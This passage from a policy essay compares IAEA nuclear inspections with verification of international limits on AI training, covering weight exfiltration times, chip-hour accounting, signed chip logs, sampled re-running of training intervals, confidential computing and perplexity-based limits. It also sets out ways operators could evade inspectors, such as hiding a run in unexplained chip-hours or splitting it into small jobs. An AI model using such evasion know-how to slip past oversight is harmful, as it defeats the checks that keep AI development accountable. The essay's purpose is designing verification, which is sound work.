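
The people responsible may also be far from the chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Inspectors at the data centre could see the machines but might find nobody who knew what the machines were computing. Under the protocol, a site includes buildings that provide essential services, but it could not reasonably include every place from which a customer logs in. An AI agreement would instead need to give inspectors a right to see records of who used the chips, and make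 each state answer for its part of the work. The draft treaty tries to create that duty by requiring each state to prohibit the individual activities on its own territory.

### Why two hours is too long

Suppose a banned model's weights take up one terabyte, and the data centre has a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, and each byte is eight bits, so copying the weights elsewhere takes

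(10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

That is a little over 13 minutes, so the same connection could carry nine such files during a two-hour notice period. Deleting the original can be even quicker, because an operator that has encrypted the file only has to destroy the key.

Chips would take longer to remove than a file. A data centre with 10,000 chips might have 1,250 servers. If 20 crews each took ten minutes per server, removing them all would take more than ten hours, and inspectors could notice the lorries or the empty racks. Two hours' notice would therefore be short enough for a chip count but far too long for a search for a file. With 24 hours' notice, a well-prepared operator could remove both the chips and the file.

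The right to watch the exits, which Scher and colleagues include and Article 4 of the protocol lacks, would help inspectors detect the removal of servers. It would also help with portable drives, because the draft treaty, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, allows officials to inspect people as they leave. But watching the exits would not detect weights sent over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that joint monitoring of network traffic could reduce the risk of someone moving weights improperly. A limit on outgoing traffic could also slow the transfer. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, but a large data centre that serves customers would probably need a much faster connection.

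Even if inspectors watched the connection, they could not be sure where the model was. The IAEA can draw up a material balance because uranium moved to another building is no longer in the first one, whereas a file can be in both. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data. Inspectors who saw an operator delete a banned model could therefore not conclude that no copies remained.

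Occasional visits also fit badly with the speed of training. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, then 10,000 of them, working together equally efficiently, need

730 days ÷ (10,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.2 days

or about 28 hours. A data centre could start a banned run on Monday morning, finish it on Tuesday afternoon and be serving ordinary customers when inspectors arrived on Wednesday. Shorter notice would not solve this problem unless inspectors happened to choose the right day.

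The evidence therefore has to exist before inspectors ask for access, in a form that the operator cannot alter. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the treaty data. They find that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly, and they propose monitoring computing continuously, with visits as a backstop. The IAEA already relies on cameras and seals at declared facilities. AI inspections would have to rely on such monitoring much more, since inspectors can learn so little about the past from a visit alone.

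### What could replace a swipe

At Kalaye, uranium particles survived months of renovation and contradicted Iran's account of the workshop. Computation leaves no comparable trace on a chip. A chip used to train a banned model looks the same afterward as one used to answer customers' questions, and the next job overwrites its memory. Someone may keep the model or the records of the training run, but inspectors cannot count on finding them.

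Researchers have proposed several substitutes, each of which covers only part of what a swipe can reveal.

| Substitute | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether declared chips are where they should be | They reveal nothing about how anyone used the chips | The method is simple, but no body has the authority to demand the lists |
| Power records | Roughly how hard the chips worked, and when | Different jobs can use similar amounts of power | Researchers still need better sensors and better models of power use |
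| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared job | The operator must trust the device not to leak secrets | Engineers need to develop suitable taps and methods of analysis |
| Protected logs from the chips | Which code, data and model a chip ran | The operator may break the chip's security | Limited versions exist, but robust ones may need new chips |
| Re-running parts of a declared run | Whether the declared code and data produce the declared result | It cannot detect work on chips outside the declared run | Researchers have yet to rule out faked records |
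| Interviews and whistleblowers | Work that machines did not record | Staff may lie or stay silent | Available now |

**Chip counts** are most like an ordinary nuclear inspection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research describes how inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and audit security. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds an encouraging precedent in a treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured inspections focused on counting specific hardware. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years.

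*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) gives chip inventories a low rating for now because no international body can compel a company to submit a list. This is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's rating, which is for a physical arrangement that data centres could largely build from existing fences and cameras.

**Power records** could support something like a nuclear material balance. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours in a month gives the total available "chip-hours". Inspectors then subtract the hours that the operator has declared for particular jobs and the hours when the chips were idle:

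unexplained chip-hours = total − declared work − idle time

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If declared work accounts for 6.5 million and the operator says that chips were idle for another 0.4 million, 0.3 million remain unexplained, about 4 per cent of the total. On the figures used by Scher and colleagues, a run at the banned 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so even a gap this small is large enough to hide the entire run.

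A busy chip draws more power than an idle one, so meters would help inspectors test the claim about idle time, but they would have to be very accurate. The calculation also depends on how efficiently the declared jobs used the chips, because an operator could exaggerate the time a job needed and use the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues list how to estimate a job's best possible efficiency, and the power it should draw, among the unsolved research problems. Scher and Thiergart warn of extra difficulty at data centres that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

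**Protected logs** could provide a much more direct answer. A chip could sign a record of each job with a secret digital key, so that nobody could forge the record later. The chip would also need "secure boot", which lets it run only approved system software, so that an operator couldn't switch off the logging. Baker and colleagues say developers have already released a limited version of the signed records.

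They are much less confident about the security of current chips. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break the security of an Intel component in 2020, despite its high security certification. A government that had physical possession of the chips and years to work on them could presumably do better. Fixing the weakness might mean replacing millions of chips. Inspectors could look for signs of tampering, but a purely digital attack might leave none.

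**Re-running** tests a declared training run by repeating only part of it. Developers usually save copies of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector can take one copy, apply the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. If a run has 1,000 such intervals, re-running 50 of them at random takes about 5 per cent of the original computation. This gives the inspector a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified interval if the operator has falsified 100, but only about a 40 per cent chance if it has falsified ten.

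A small cluster is enough for the test. For a permitted run of 10²³ FLOP, 5 per cent is 5 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s could complete in less than four days. But both sides must trust the cluster, and Baker and colleagues say that such clusters still have to be built. Researchers also need reliable ways to detect code and data designed to fool the test. Small differences in the order of calculations can change a result slightly, so inspectors would have to tolerate some mismatch, and cheating that stayed within that tolerance might go undetected.

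Sampling could also catch a large run that an operator has disguised as many small ones. Harack and colleagues consider a project split into a thousand jobs. If inspectors had a 1 per cent chance of examining each job at the data centre, they would expect to see ten pieces of the project and would almost certainly see at least one. They would still have to recognise it, and a small piece of a banned run might look much like a student's experiment.

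**Interviews** are the most readily available substitute, along with whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues cite complementary access as a precedent for interviewing operators, but the precedent is limited because the protocol gives inspectors no power to compel interviews. An AI agreement would have to state that power explicitly. Including it would be worth the effort, since engineers remember what they did in a training run after the chips have been reassigned to other work. Their reliability as witnesses depends on how much they fear their government, so Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

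These methods would be most useful together. An operator might fake a log, but it would also have to make the log match the power meter readings, the network data and staff accounts. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. The draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the field as held back partly by the lack of a shared vision.

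An early agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on people in data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, if governments have the political will. The draft treaty applies the same principle strictly by requiring operators to switch off chips if inspectors cannot verify what they are doing. Operators would then lose the use of their chips when the verification technology fell short, which would give them a good reason to help improve it.

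### Protecting weights, methods and customers

Managed access would be harder at an AI company than at most nuclear sites. At a nuclear site, a cover can hide the shape of a centrifuge rotor while inspectors count the steel. At an AI company, the files that inspectors need as evidence are often the ones the company needs to keep secret. To learn how a company trained a model, inspectors may need its code, its data and copies of its weights, which are what a competitor or foreign government would most like to steal.

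The draft by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on traditional precautions. A state must give inspectors supervised access to the training code and data, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the training facility. These rules protect the weights fairly well, since an inspector could not memorise a terabyte of data. They protect training methods much less well, because an engineer could remember a clever technique after reading a few lines of code and use it in a later job.

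Computers allow a form of managed access that would be hard to match in a nuclear workshop. In "confidential computing", the company supplies its encrypted model and the inspectorate supplies an encrypted test. Both sides examine the program that will run the test on the model, and the hardware then runs that program and releases only the result. Baker and colleagues note that a plain "pass" or "fail" reveals very little about the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has piloted existing versions of the technology with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenMined, which works on privacy technology.

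This is the same idea as the information barrier that researchers developed for warheads, and it has the same drawback, which is that both sides have to trust the box. Harack and colleagues propose building a data centre that the parties check together and could use for such tests. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) presents such tools as a way to make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. That seems realistic for narrow questions, such as whether a file is the one the company declared. An unexpected "fail" would be harder to deal with, because inspectors would need to look inside the model or its training records to find the cause.

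A digital fingerprint could help with the narrow questions. During training, the company uses a formula to compute a short code from each saved copy of the weights and gives the codes to the inspectorate. The codes do not reveal the weights. If inspectors later ask to re-run an interval of training, the company has to produce a file that matches the code, so it cannot substitute another one unnoticed.

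An agreement that limited only training would raise few problems over customer data, because inspectors would need to know only whether the chips were training a model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than ordinary use did, so slower cables could limit a cluster to permitted work without anyone reading customers' conversations. Enforcing a ban on certain uses would be far more intrusive. To find out whether someone was using a permitted model to design a banned one, an inspector or an automated filter would have to examine the content of their conversations. Scher and colleagues agree that such use is much harder to verify than the creation of a new model.

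Military data centres would strain any agreement the most. The draft treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities, though Scher and colleagues concede that states might see the difference as unfair. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces may want to keep the location of their chips secret. Under Article 7 of the protocol, managed access must still let inspectors reach a credible finding. An AI agreement would need the same minimum, because a state that could exempt its military clusters could train a banned model there.

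### Inspectors need something to measure

The IAEA can express its findings in kilograms of uranium and percentages of uranium-235. AI has no equally settled unit for what governments worry about, as two proposals from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, showed in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with "perplexity" as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for laboratories to agree on limits to how smart AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

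Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text consists of "tokens", which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually appeared, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities at roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and wanted developers to stop at a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

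Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that different companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum of the logarithms in the formula is −700 for both. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their models score 0.70 and 0.50, and the second seems far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem. Inspectors would still need an agreed text that no model had seen in training, and a way to make sure the company had handed over its best model.

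Models may also become more capable without predicting text any better. For example, developers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If a limit on perplexity pushed companies towards this method, inspectors could correctly find that every company complied while the models became more dangerous in ways the limit did not cover.

A limit on computation is easier to inspect, because the number of chips, their speed and the time they run cap the total. But computation is only a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, though they say nobody can confidently predict that before training. They also expect better methods to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable each year, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models. It is probably more practical to have inspectors enforce a limit on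 computation, and to use capability tests to decide when to lower it. Companies and states would then know in advance what inspectors could treat as a violation.

### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Many people have rejected the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Krawec cites several critics, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for governing AI. Krawec says such objections usually concern the organisation as a whole and point to differences in technology, enforcement or the role of states. Krawec instead assesses 24 of the Agency's verification tools separately. For example, a shared database of public information could work for AI without a treaty or anyone's consent, and Krawec rates it highly feasible.

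This is a fair answer to a sweeping rejection, but specific difficulties remain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who favour learning from arms control, list three. One is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous as well as whether an object is present. Nuclear technology also has both peaceful and military uses, since a centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, and AI inspectors have no equally good measurement.

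Inspection rules for AI would also have to keep up with rapid changes in the technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months, while the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely lasted since 1997. The Additional Protocol's rule that the Board of Governors must approve a new technique would be a poor model here. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body make urgent changes to the limits immediately, but the changes would need the executive council's approval to last beyond 30 days. This would be quick enough, though governments may be reluctant to give one official so much power over a valuable industry.

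Staffing might be the hardest practical problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could train ordinary technicians to count chips and check seals, but it would need much scarcer specialists to recognise a disguised training run. Those specialists could leave for a company whose competitors they had just inspected, and confidentiality rules are hard to enforce against former inspectors, as Brazil pointed out during negotiations on the protocol.

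Supporters of AI verification answer that nuclear agreements also looked difficult before the tools to verify them existed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* credits verification technology with enabling extraordinary international coordination on nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They write that, on a pessimistic reading of history, no agreement has ever significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. They still see some hope because AI depends on physical chips, which states can control more easily than data or algorithms.

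The comparison is weakest on who would accept inspection. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China above all, and both have largely exempted themselves from the IAEA system, so the agreement could not simply copy it.

The better precedent for this part may be the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to trust an international secretariat, and neither could claim that the other had escaped inspection. Scher and colleagues follow this approach by putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the data centres. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the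 inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles, which could leave only by the gate.
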